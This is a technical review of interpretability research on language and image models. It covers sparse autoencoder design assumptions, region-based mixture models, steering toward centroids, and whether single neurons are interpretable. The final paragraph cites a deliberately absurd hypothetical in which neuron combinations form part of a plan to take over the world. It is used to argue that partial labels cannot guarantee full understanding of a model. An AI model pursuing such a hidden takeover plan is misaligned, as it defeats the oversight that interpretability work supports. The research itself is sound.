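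A unit can steer badly even if it is not a theme and has an accurate label. Suppose an engineer wants to move the point (0, 1) a quarter of the way around the circle to (1, 0) by adding the unit's dictionary vector, which is also (1, 0). Adding it once gives (1, 1), which is halfway to the target in angle but 41% too far from the centre. Adding more of it brings the angle closer but moves the point further off the circle. The correct displacement is (1, −1), and a different starting point would need a different displacement.

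### What each SAE design assumes

The region on which a unit fires also depends on the SAE's design. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed that each design builds in an assumption about the shape of concepts. In a standard SAE, a unit fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU SAEs work the same way, except that a unit must also reach a minimum strength to fire. Such a unit can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates the concept from everything else. For example, if mild temperatures lie on a line between cold and hot ones, no single flat boundary can isolate them.

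A unit in a TopK SAE fires only if its activation is among the k largest, so the region where it fires depends on the other units. This suits concepts that lie at different angles from the origin. But fixing the number of active units also means assuming that every concept has the same number of dimensions, which would be wrong if truth is one-dimensional and the days of the week are two-dimensional.

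Hindupur and colleagues tested these designs on artificial data and real activations in which concepts broke the designs' assumptions, and each SAE missed the concepts that didn't fit its own assumptions. They then built a design called SpaDE to handle both problems, and it found concepts that the others had missed. But they don't expect any single design to be best for every model.

Llama's representations of the weekdays show the same effect. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, TopK units divided the space around the weekdays by angle, while the units of standard SAEs divided it with flat boundaries. When two SAEs decompose the same activations differently, the difference may therefore come entirely from their designs. The absence of an SAE unit for a concept is also only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

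### SAEs on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the models' activations. They then used a common interpretability test in which a language model writes a description of each unit from examples of text that activate it. The language model then uses that description to predict whether the unit fires on marked tokens in a text.

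In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, units from the random networks scored about as well as units from the trained one. The gap was wider in small models. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance. Units from a random network can score well because a given token always enters the network as the same vector, so an SAE can still learn units that fire on particular tokens. These units tended to fire on only one or a few different tokens in every layer, while units in the trained network's later layers fired on a wider range.

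A high score on this test therefore can't show that a unit reflects anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs trained on real models may still find meaningful features. If the goal is to catalogue what a collection of texts contains, it may not matter much whether a unit reflects the model's training or patterns already in the text. But showing that a unit is a variable in the model's computation requires evidence that an untrained network could not provide.

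*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used a normal trained model and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, the dictionary vectors had to stay close to their random starting values throughout training. SAEs with such restrictions came close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on probing with a few units (0.69 against 0.72), and matched them on a test of editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). So a successful edit with SAE features doesn't show that the SAE has found the model's own units.

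### Blocks of dimensions as units

One remedy for dilution is to give each unit several dimensions. Goodfire's *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) does this by arranging dictionary vectors in small blocks and representing each activation with only a few blocks. Within an active block, the vectors' strengths can take any values, including negative ones. Their combined size shows how strongly a concept is present, and their proportions show where on the concept's shape the activation lies. A single block could therefore represent the whole circle of weekdays.

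On artificial data made by summing known shapes, the best-matching block reconstructed 93% to 97% of the variance in a shape's contribution, compared with 53% for an ordinary SAE. The region model of Shafran and colleagues reached only 38%, because it treats an activation as belonging to one region or another rather than as a sum. However, the test favours blocks, since the researchers generated the data in the way their method assumes.

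A better check used the image network InceptionV1, where earlier work had found neurons that each detect curves at particular angles. Each ordinary SAE feature also covers a narrow range of angles, but Fel and colleagues found a single block that responded to curves at every angle. They conclude that the neurons were all responding to one continuous feature. In DINOv3, a more recent image model, blocks used an average of about three of the 16 dimensions available. One block covers cabbages and cauliflowers, and images generated for different positions within it change smoothly from leaves to florets. This block is a theme with a continuous variable inside it, although the generated images don't show whether DINOv3 computes with that variable.

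Blocks can represent such features, but they do not guarantee that training will put each concept in one block. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) addresses this by using labelled objects in images to guide training. This gives up one of the main advantages of SAEs, which is that they need no labels.

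## Models that divide activation space into regions

SAEs and block methods rebuild an activation as a sum of vectors that mean the same thing everywhere in the space. A region model first finds which part of the space an activation lies in, then describes its position with directions that apply only there. A region can have a theme, and researchers can also steer an activation into it, although Girrbach and Akata contrasted thematic components with steerable directions.

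### A centre, a few directions and some noise

Shafran and colleagues published the main study of this kind in February 2026. They used a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s that, to their knowledge, nobody had applied to language models before. Each region k has a centroid μₖ and a matrix Wₖ, whose columns are a few local directions. The model generates an activation by picking a region with probability πₖ and then computing

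x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise.

Here z is a short list of numbers, drawn from a standard normal distribution, that gives the activation's position along the local directions. The noise is independent in each coordinate, and its variances are the same in every region. Each region is therefore a Gaussian cloud stretched along its local directions. Rotating those directions within the subspace they span leaves the cloud unchanged, so the subspace has a definite meaning, but a single column of Wₖ may not.

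The model uses Bayes' rule to assign an activation to a region. The responsibility of region k is πₖ times the density of its cloud at x, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all regions. The density depends on the cloud's shape as well as the distance to its centroid. Suppose two regions are equally common and the noise has variance 1. Region A has its centroid at (0, 0) and one local direction, (3, 0). Region B has its centroid at (6, 0) and one local direction, (0, 3). The activation (4, 0) is closer to B's centroid, but A's cloud stretches towards it, so A gets 77% of the responsibility. The best estimate of z in region A is 1.2. The model then describes the activation as A's centroid plus a shift of (3.6, 0), and treats the remaining (0.4, 0) as noise.

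Shafran and colleagues trained 12 of these models on residual stream activations from two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each model had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten local directions per region. They set the initial centroids with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then trained the centroids, directions and noise together to make 100 million activations as probable as possible.

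### Two kinds of edit

The model allows two ways to change an activation x. One moves it part of the way to a centroid μ, x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ, where α is between 0 and 1. The other shifts it along a region's local directions W, x′ = x + Wv, where v sets the direction and size of the shift.

The displacement in the first edit, α(μ − x), depends on where the activation starts, which is useful for curved features. In the earlier circle example, moving the point (0, 1) to (1, 0) took a displacement of (1, −1), which is what the edit gives when α is 1 and the centroid is at (1, 0). But the edit also removes part of the original activation. With α at 0.5, the difference between any two edited activations is half what it was.

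In Shafran and colleagues' examples, moving towards a region's centroid usually brings out a broad subject, and moving along a local direction then refines it. In Llama, moving towards the centroid of a film region promotes words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom". One of the region's local directions promotes "fantasy" and "RPG", and another promotes "detective" and "espionage". A different region centres on the word "National". Its centroid promotes "Museum" and "Association", while its local directions separate sports leagues from government committees.

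### Broad and narrow regions

The film region is broad and the "National" region is narrow. To find out how common each type is, Shafran and colleagues had the language model GPT-5-mini classify a sample of regions, using 25 texts from each. In Llama, most regions were broad, even with 32,000 of them. In Gemma, adding regions increased the share of narrow ones, which centred on particular tokens. The researchers suggest that the models may differ because of how they normalise activations or compute attention. Whether an activation space looks thematic therefore depends on the model and, to some extent, on how finely researchers divide it.

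Local directions in broad regions more often separated meanings, while those in narrow regions more often separated forms, such as capital and lowercase letters. As the number of regions grew, more of the directions separated meanings. The classification of directions by meaning or form is less reliable than the classification of regions as broad or narrow. Human annotators agreed perfectly about which regions were broad, but their agreement about meaning and form was only 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

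A concept can also extend over several regions. One neighbourhood in the Llama model has separate regions for happiness, surprise and other emotions. The team took 670 regions from the models with 8,000 regions and used GPT-5-mini to count how many of each region's three nearest neighbours shared its theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, at least two in 36%, and all three in 20%. The team gives no comparison figure for randomly chosen regions. The direction view also predicts such neighbourhoods, as it does in Beckmann and Queloz's cat example.

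### How much the regions explain

Shafran and colleagues also compared how interpretable each method's decompositions are. For each method, they split 50 activations into parts and measured the share of the parts' total length that came from interpretable parts. This share averaged 0.96 for the region models and 0.29 for public SAEs.

The two figures come from different procedures, however. For the SAEs, a language model checked whether each active unit's existing description fitted the text, so a bad description counted against a good unit. For the shift within a region, graduate students compared the activation with its ten nearest neighbours in the region's local coordinates and with the ten furthest points. They counted the shift as interpretable if the activation and its neighbours shared a concept that was weak or absent in the distant points. This test doesn't require a description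 written in advance. The measure of length also favours regions, because a centroid includes whatever all activations at that layer have in common, whereas an SAE can put this in its constant term b, which the measure leaves out.

The region models were more interpretable, but in most settings they reconstructed activations with more error than the SAEs did. At layer 8 of Llama, however, the region models had about a fifth of the SAE's error. Using only the nearest k-means centroid gave 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of a region model of the same size, so the local directions capture real structure in the activations. The region models also assign every activation to some region, including unusual activations that no region describes well.

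Fel and colleagues found a more basic limit in their test on summed shapes, which is that a mixture chooses among regions and doesn't add them. Suppose that, for a text about a film festival in Paris, the film region and the Paris region each get 50% of the responsibility. This means that each region is equally likely to have produced the activation, not that both subjects are present. A mixture would need 10,000 regions to cover every combination of 100 subjects and 100 places, while a model that could add vectors would need only 200 vectors. Local directions reduce the problem, since a film region might have a direction for countries. Fel and colleagues suggest a version in which several factor analyzers can be active at once, but they did not build one.

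### Which variables lie in the centroids?

Shafran and colleagues used a benchmark to test whether these parts matter to the model's computation. A method must isolate a known variable and change the model's answers by editing it. In three tasks, the variable is a place's continent, country or language. The fourth task uses multiple-choice questions, and the variable is the position of the correct answer in the list.

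The comparison also covers PCA, desiderata-based masking (DBM) and distributed alignment search (DAS). PCA uses the directions along which activations vary most. DBM uses labelled data to choose which of a given set of components to edit, while DAS uses it to learn the directions themselves. The region models and SAEs learned their components without labels, but DBM then selected the relevant ones. The scores are percentages.

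| Model | Variable | PCA | SAE | Regions (MFA) | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
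| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The region models did better than the SAEs on all eight tasks and better than DBM on five. DAS did best on six, with a large lead on answer position. On that task in Llama, even PCA did better than the region model.

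Shafran and colleagues tested the effect of removing the local directions in Gemma by letting DBM choose only among centroids. Scores on facts about places barely changed, at 86% for continent, 64% for language and 59% for country, but the score on answer position fell from 80% to 39%. Moving an activation to a different region can therefore change which continent the model represents. But two questions in the same region can have their correct answers in different positions, so changing the position requires moving the activation within the region. Some variables thus appear in this decomposition only as directions inside a region, and a catalogue of regions and their themes would miss them.

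For this experiment, the team fitted new, much smaller models to the benchmark's own prompts, with 25 or 50 regions for the place tasks and 100 or 250 for answer position. These regions were not the broad themes described above. A region in the place tasks may be little more than a group of prompts about similar places.

Regions also weren't necessary for facts about places, where a single factor analyzer, with one set of directions for the whole space, matched the region models. As with the two cooking clusters, the same variable can be described as a difference between regions or as a direction. On answer position, the single analyzer reached only 35% in both models. Some of its gap with the region models may be due to size, because it had 25 or 50 directions in total, while they had that many in *each* region. DAS, which is supervised, reached 92% with one learned set of directions for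 all inputs, so answer position can be found without local directions. The unsupervised method found it only after dividing up the space.

### Steering towards a centroid

Shafran and colleagues tested the large region models by steering. For each of 250 randomly chosen centroids per model, they had the language model continue the words "I think that" while they moved its activations towards the centroid. They tried 15 strengths and generated eight continuations at each. Another model rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they matched a description of the region. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best strength. They tested SAE features and difference-in-means vectors the same way, except that they added the vectors to the activations instead of moving the activations towards them.

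The centroids' median score was roughly twice that of the SAEs in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at Llama's layer 8. Using more regions did not consistently raise the score. ReFT-r1, which learns steering vectors from labelled examples, and telling the model what to discuss both did better than centroids.

A preliminary test on one layer of Gemma supports the idea that a centroid is a location. Adding centroids to activations, as if they were ordinary steering vectors, lowered the mean score from 0.24 to 0.12. SAE features scored slightly higher with addition, at 0.20 against 0.18. All of these scores are low on a scale that goes up to 2, so a typical centroid was far from a reliable way to steer the model.

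The comparison doesn't hold the concept fixed, because the judge scored each centroid against a description of its region and each SAE feature against its public label. A broad subject such as films may be easier to bring into a continuation than a narrow one, and some of the SAE labels may be wrong. Centroids scored higher overall because their text matched their descriptions better, but it was usually a little less fluent. In Gemma's earlier layer, the fluency ratings were 0.84 to 0.87 for centroids and 0.97 for SAE features. We would expect lower fluency from an edit that erases part of the original activation.

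Some researchers use regions to choose how to shift a model's activations. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes a method that divides the activations for each of two concepts into clusters and matches the clusters of one concept with those of the other. The method then uses the cluster centroids as anchors for local edits, so the steering vector from one concept to the other can vary with the starting point instead of being the same everywhere.

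### Regions that mix images and text

Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, applied the same method to two models that process both images and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. In these models, image patches pass through the same residual stream as words. They fitted 8,192 regions per layer and called a region mixed if images and text each made up more than 20% of its activations.

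The number of mixed regions in LLaVA rose from zero at layer 8 to 55 at layer 16 and 472 at layer 29. In Qwen, it fell from 464 at layer 9 to 61 at layer 18, then rose to 128 at layer 27. The high count at layer 9 fits Qwen's design, which feeds image information into several early layers. Some mixed regions had a clear subject, such as one in LLaVA that responded to pictures of rockets and text about launches, and one in Qwen that responded to polar bears in both pictures and text. Mixed regions made up less than 6% of the total at every layer measured.

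Moving activations towards centroids also steered these models, mostly better than difference-in-means vectors or the features of an SAE built for such models. In LLaVA's layer 8, moving image activations towards regions dominated by images scored 1.31 out of 2, against 0.23 for the SAE and 0.09 for difference in means. Moving them towards regions dominated by text scored 1.24, although no region at that layer mixed image and text activations. People rated 80 outputs, giving centroid steering a median of 1.64, prompting 1.43, and the SAE and difference in means about 0.3 each.

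These scores are much higher than those in the text-only study, but Kachko and colleagues steered the activations of a neutral grey picture, which made the task easier because the edit had almost nothing to preserve. They also computed the difference-in-means vectors from sentences, which puts that method at a disadvantage on image activations. The results show that replacing the content of an activation with a region's typical content can change the topic of the model's output. They are weaker evidence on whether one can change a single thing in a detailed picture and keep the rest.

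The local coordinates also helped match related inputs. The task was to match a photograph of an object to a picture of the object's written name, chosen from 1,000 candidates. At Qwen's layer 27, comparing raw activations found the right picture 14.9% of the time, while comparing the activations' responsibilities and local coordinates found it 48.6% of the time. Whitened activations weren't tested, so part of the gain may come from better scaling rather than from the regions.

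### Lobes among dictionary vectors

The regions described so far contain activations, but an SAE's dictionary vectors also form groups. Li and colleagues studied these groups in 2024, using an SAE with about 16,000 units trained on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. They recorded which units fired in the same 256-token stretches across 50,000 documents, and grouped units that tended to fire together, without using the units' vectors. They then checked whether the vectors in each group also pointed in similar directions.

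When the researchers divided the units into two groups, or "lobes", one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. With three groups, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers. A linear classifier predicted a unit's lobe from its dictionary vector 74 standard deviations better than from a random vector. Agreement between groups based on firing and groups based on vectors was 954 standard deviations above chance. With so many units, even a modest relationship can produce numbers this large, so they show that the pattern is real but don't establish that it is strong.

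This is good evidence that SAE dictionaries have a thematic layout, but the themes belong to groups of thousands of units. A single unit in the code lobe could still respond specifically to closing brackets. Li and colleagues ask whether single units are the right scale for analysis, and they don't explain why the lobes form. Absorption might contribute. If the vectors of a "Python" unit and a "JavaScript" unit each contain part of a general "code" direction, the vectors will be similar even though each unit is specific to one language.

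At a smaller scale, the same study looked for steps that repeat across pairs of words, such as the step from a country to its capital. A search among the SAE's vectors found mostly noise. In the model's early activations, one cause was word length, since "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria". The researchers removed such irrelevant differences with a method that requires knowing which pairs belong together, and the steps then lined up much better. The same model can therefore have subject groupings at one scale and shared directions at another.

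*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured much smaller groups of similar vectors, in SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, by counting the dimensions needed to capture 80% of the variation within each group. The median group had 2.18 vectors per dimension in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral, which the paper interprets as a sign that several units share one low-dimensional structure. But even perpendicular vectors of equal length would score between 1.25 and 1.5, because the measure ignores a fifth of the variation. The evidence is therefore much stronger for GPT-2 than for Mistral.

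Jake Mendel, an interpretability researcher, argued in 2024 that superposition can't explain why related vectors are neighbours. If features overlap only for lack of room, it shouldn't matter which ones overlap. Giving each feature a random, nearly perpendicular direction, while keeping the texts it fires on the same, would leave the list of features just as complete but destroy the lobes and the order of the weekdays around their circle. If the model uses the original arrangement, a list of features with good labels is not a full explanation.

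Mendel also described how clusters could arise even if the model doesn't compute with them. Suppose the distance between two sentences in a space always matched how much they differ in meaning. A sentence about blue boats would lie near sentences about boats and near sentences about blue things. Clusters would appear, and a method like an SAE might find them, but they would be a by-product of the way the space measures meaning. This is only a possibility, and it doesn't refute the weaker claim that many features are linear, since Garg and colleagues showed that even tightly bundled vectors can be read separately. But it does mean that finding a thematic cluster, among activations or dictionary vectors, doesn't establish that the theme is a unit of the model's computation.

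### A different kind of centroid

*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) also uses the words "region" and "centroid", but with different meanings. A network built from linear steps and ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero, divides its input space into regions. Each region is a set of inputs to which the network applies the same linear map and offset, whether or not many activations gather there.

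The centroid of such a region is the sum of the rows of the map's matrix. For the map (x₁, x₂) → (x₁ + 2x₂, 3x₁), the rows are (1, 2) and (3, 0), so the centroid is (4, 2). Each entry is the amount the sum of the map's outputs changes when the corresponding input increases by 1. The centroid is not an average of activations, and it may lie outside its region. For smooth networks such as transformers, Walker and colleagues sum the rows of the matrix of derivatives at each input.

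They hypothesise that features are linear directions among these centroids, which is a version of the direction view and doesn't support thematic clusters. Using centroids is meant to address the main weakness of ordinary probes, which can find properties that a network represents but doesn't use. In one experiment, they trained networks to classify pictures of clothing with added colours. A linear probe could read the colour from the activations even when it was irrelevant to the task, but could read it from the centroids only to the extent that colour helped with the task.

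However, the row sum discards a lot of information. If raising one input increases one output and reduces another by the same amount, the two effects cancel and neither appears in the centroid. In another experiment, Walker and colleagues trained probes on likely and unlikely text in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on true and false statements. Probes on centroids transferred better than probes on activations, which they take as a sign that centroids capture the act of producing a true statement. But a probe that tracked only probability could produce the same result, as in Marks and Tegmark's control.

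## Evidence from single neurons

Researchers found the units in the previous sections by applying a method to a model, such as a probe, a dictionary or a set of regions, so a unit may look like a theme only because of the method. Neurons don't have this problem, because the model's weights determine what each one computes. We can therefore ask whether a neuron's content is one concept, a theme or an arbitrary mixture.

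These neurons sit in a transformer's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. In most current models, a neuron applies two vectors, g and u, to the residual stream x and computes

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x).

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so g acts as a gate. The neuron adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is its fixed output vector. Suppose g·x is 3, which opens the gate. If u·x is 2, a is about 5.7, and if u·x is −2, a is about −5.7 and the neuron adds the opposite vector. The two signs are called the neuron's poles, and quite different inputs can produce them.

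A neuron is therefore a fixed direction on its output side. Its input side is more complicated, because it multiplies two readouts.

### Why the field turned away from neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the same year, OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half the variance in activations for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

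The usual explanation is superposition, in which features share neurons because there are more features than neurons, and the groupings may be arbitrary. Anthropic concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find better units.

Polysemanticity and superposition are different, however. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, which lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but nothing is in superposition, because there are as many dimensions as features. Superposition could also occur without polysemantic neurons. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, which all write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. If each neuron represented a different feature, the residual stream would carry more features than it has dimensions.

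### The cat-and-car neuron

The most famous polysemantic neuron is unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition network. The neuron fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper that made it a standard example. In October 2026 he, by then at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this neuron and many others.

Cammarata's new interpretation is that the neuron detects V shapes. It also fires on fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. It doesn't fire on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and round shapes inhibit it. Anyone who looks hard enough can find a common thread in a few pictures, so an interpretation is more convincing if it also covers pictures that nobody used to form it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*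 reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. If a cat's face activates the neuron more than an equally pointed shape that isn't a cat, the V shape is only part of what the neuron detects.

For cases where no single description fits, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron in training starts to respond to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was small, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the combination arbitrary. *I Can See Everything*, thezvi's commentary on the essay, quotes another case, in which a neuron in a frontier language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on strings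 of encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Decoding the addresses and translating the Bengali led back to "pr".

Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about small networks. Under superposition, unrelated things share a neuron because there are too few neurons, so smaller networks should have more arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found interpretable neurons at every size. In the smaller networks, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while in the larger ones different neurons covered specific kinds. So when there were fewer neurons, they covered broader categories, which are closer to themes than to arbitrary mixtures.

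Cammarata blames the architecture for the original network's messy late layers. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, but with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% were. This is good evidence about one family of image networks, but it doesn't show that language models work the same way.

### What counts as one main job

For language models, Cammarata relies mainly on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. In that audit, about 90% of poles had a single main job, though many of these also had minor offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and the team could not yet explain the other 2% to 4%.

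These figures count each neuron's two poles separately. A neuron whose positive pole detects sarcasm and whose negative pole detects French verbs would count as two clean poles. If 10% of poles, chosen at random, were not clean, only 81% of neurons would have two clean poles, and some of those would still detect unrelated things at each pole. Treating the poles separately is reasonable, since they push the residual stream in opposite directions. But for a neuron to be a single variable, like temperature, its two poles should be opposites of some kind, as V shapes and round shapes are.

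The 90% figure also depends on judgement. Cammarata says it varies with the threshold for ignoring weak activations, the depth of the layer, and what counts as "one thing", such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count once or twice. One neuron responds mainly to the *Titanic*, and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Some of its activations looked unrelated until the team noticed that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The team's tool had missed this because it analysed only the preceding text.

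As thezvi points out, the 90% figure isn't directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023. In 2023, a neuron passed if a short explanation could predict its activations well, whereas a pole now passes if its activations appear to have one main job. The models differ too. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 study, and judged about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons to have one main meaning. Those neurons had not changed since 2023, so the whole rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a different standard.

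Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the Othello study, thinks that standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he still considers several of the essay's examples polysemantic, and calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

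In the essay, Cammarata partly anticipates the complaint about standards, saying that it matters little what counts as "one thing" and much more why things share a neuron. This is a fair answer if the question is whether networks pack concepts together arbitrarily, because "iy" and "do it yourself" share a neuron for a reason. But it doesn't help an engineer who wants to use the neuron to detect one of them. A strong activation could mean either, and the engineer can't tell which is present from knowing how they came to share a neuron.

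### Describing neurons by what they do

A stricter standard is to ask what a neuron does in the model, rather than whether the texts that activate it look alike. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, takes this approach with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs.

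Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron's activation and which later neurons it affected. They call this small network of influences a subcircuit. They then clustered each neuron's subcircuits into "modes", so that two activations belong to the same mode if the neuron plays a similar role in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one with far more causal effect than the rest. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

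One neuron mainly concerns Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" end in the same three letters, and eastern Colorado has many tornadoes. Either fact could be a reason to call the words related, but modes separate the two uses without anyone having to decide whether they are.

The team had AI agents experiment on each neuron and write a description of it. They then tested the descriptions in several ways:

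- **Detection:** A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was 95% accurate at telling such passages from random text.
- **Simulation:** The researchers switched the neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then filled in activations that a model had predicted from the description. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this recovered 73% of the damage that it was possible to repair.
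- **Synthesis:** Text written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation result is the strongest of these because it shows that the description captures much of what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. The detection result is weaker than it sounds. Suppose that a neuron fires strongly in 10 of 1,000 passages, and that the judge is right 95% of the time both on those passages and on the rest. The judge will flag nine or ten of the passages where the neuron fires strongly and about 50 of the others, so about five out of six flags will be wrong.

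Random text is also an easy comparison. If a neuron responds to shipwrecks in general but is described as responding to "the *Titanic*", a judge using that description will still do well, because few random passages mention ships. To tell a concept from a theme, the test would need passages about other shipwrecks.

### One output for unrelated inputs

Another stricter test is to look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) uses a tool called the J-lens to interpret neurons' output vectors. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both on text about the password cracker John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel of John. Judged by its inputs alone, this neuron would look clearly polysemantic. An existing automated description of when it fires didn't mention John.

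Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The John neuron passes this test, but it would fail one that required its inputs to share a subject. Both results are possible because unrelated inputs can activate the same neuron, which has only one output vector. The John neuron also doesn't represent a theme or a concept in the ordinary sense, since the password cracker and the evangelist share only a name, but that name is useful for predicting the next word.

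They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most of them. This supports the direction view, which requires a given vector to mean the same thing in different settings. It also answers an old objection to neurons, that each layer might represent things in its own way.

Another objection was that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. However, those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still follow how the model recalls it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used neurons to detect harmful text. Neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as SAE features did worse than ordinary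 probes.

### Circuits made of neurons

If neurons are good units, a small number of them should be enough to explain a behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". They scored every neuron's influence on this preference, kept the most influential ones, and set all the others to their average activations. With about 200 neurons kept, the model's preference for the right verb was almost as strong as before. When they instead set those 200 to their averages and kept the rest, the preference almost disappeared.

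The study also compared neurons with the coordinates of an MLP's output, which, like those of the residual stream, have no special status. Circuits built from these coordinates had to be about 100 times larger than circuits built from neurons. Neurons are therefore much better units than an arbitrary set of axes, as we would expect if the nonlinearity tends to make features line up with neurons.

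SAE features did somewhat better than neurons with a standard method of scoring influence, but the two did equally well with a more accurate method. This weakens the original case for SAEs, since a researcher can use neurons to get equally small circuits without training a second network or accepting its reconstruction errors.

The 200 neurons need not each stand for a concept. Singular versus plural is a simple distinction, and one neuron would be enough if concepts and neurons matched one to one. On a harder task, in which the model has to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, Arora and colleagues again found small sets of neurons for each step. The variable is then the combined effect of a set of neurons. Each neuron adds a multiple of its output vector to the residual stream, so their combined effect is also a vector, which fits the direction view better than the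 idea of one neuron per concept.

### How many neurons matter at once

Tigges and colleagues also measured how many neurons the model needs on ordinary text. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Larger models may well have neurons that are easier to read, as Cammarata says, but there are many more to read for each word.

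In the same study, neurons in two mixture-of-experts models looked very selective on the tokens that the router sent them. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens by k-means clustering instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens first, and a neuron's direction may have a clear meaning only within a region. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

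### Partial readings

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had a sensible label. As *Hindustan Times* reports it, researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but the problem is real because later layers respond to combinations of neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons, which form about 100 billion pairs. Labels for single neurons don't show which of those pairs have a meaning of their own.

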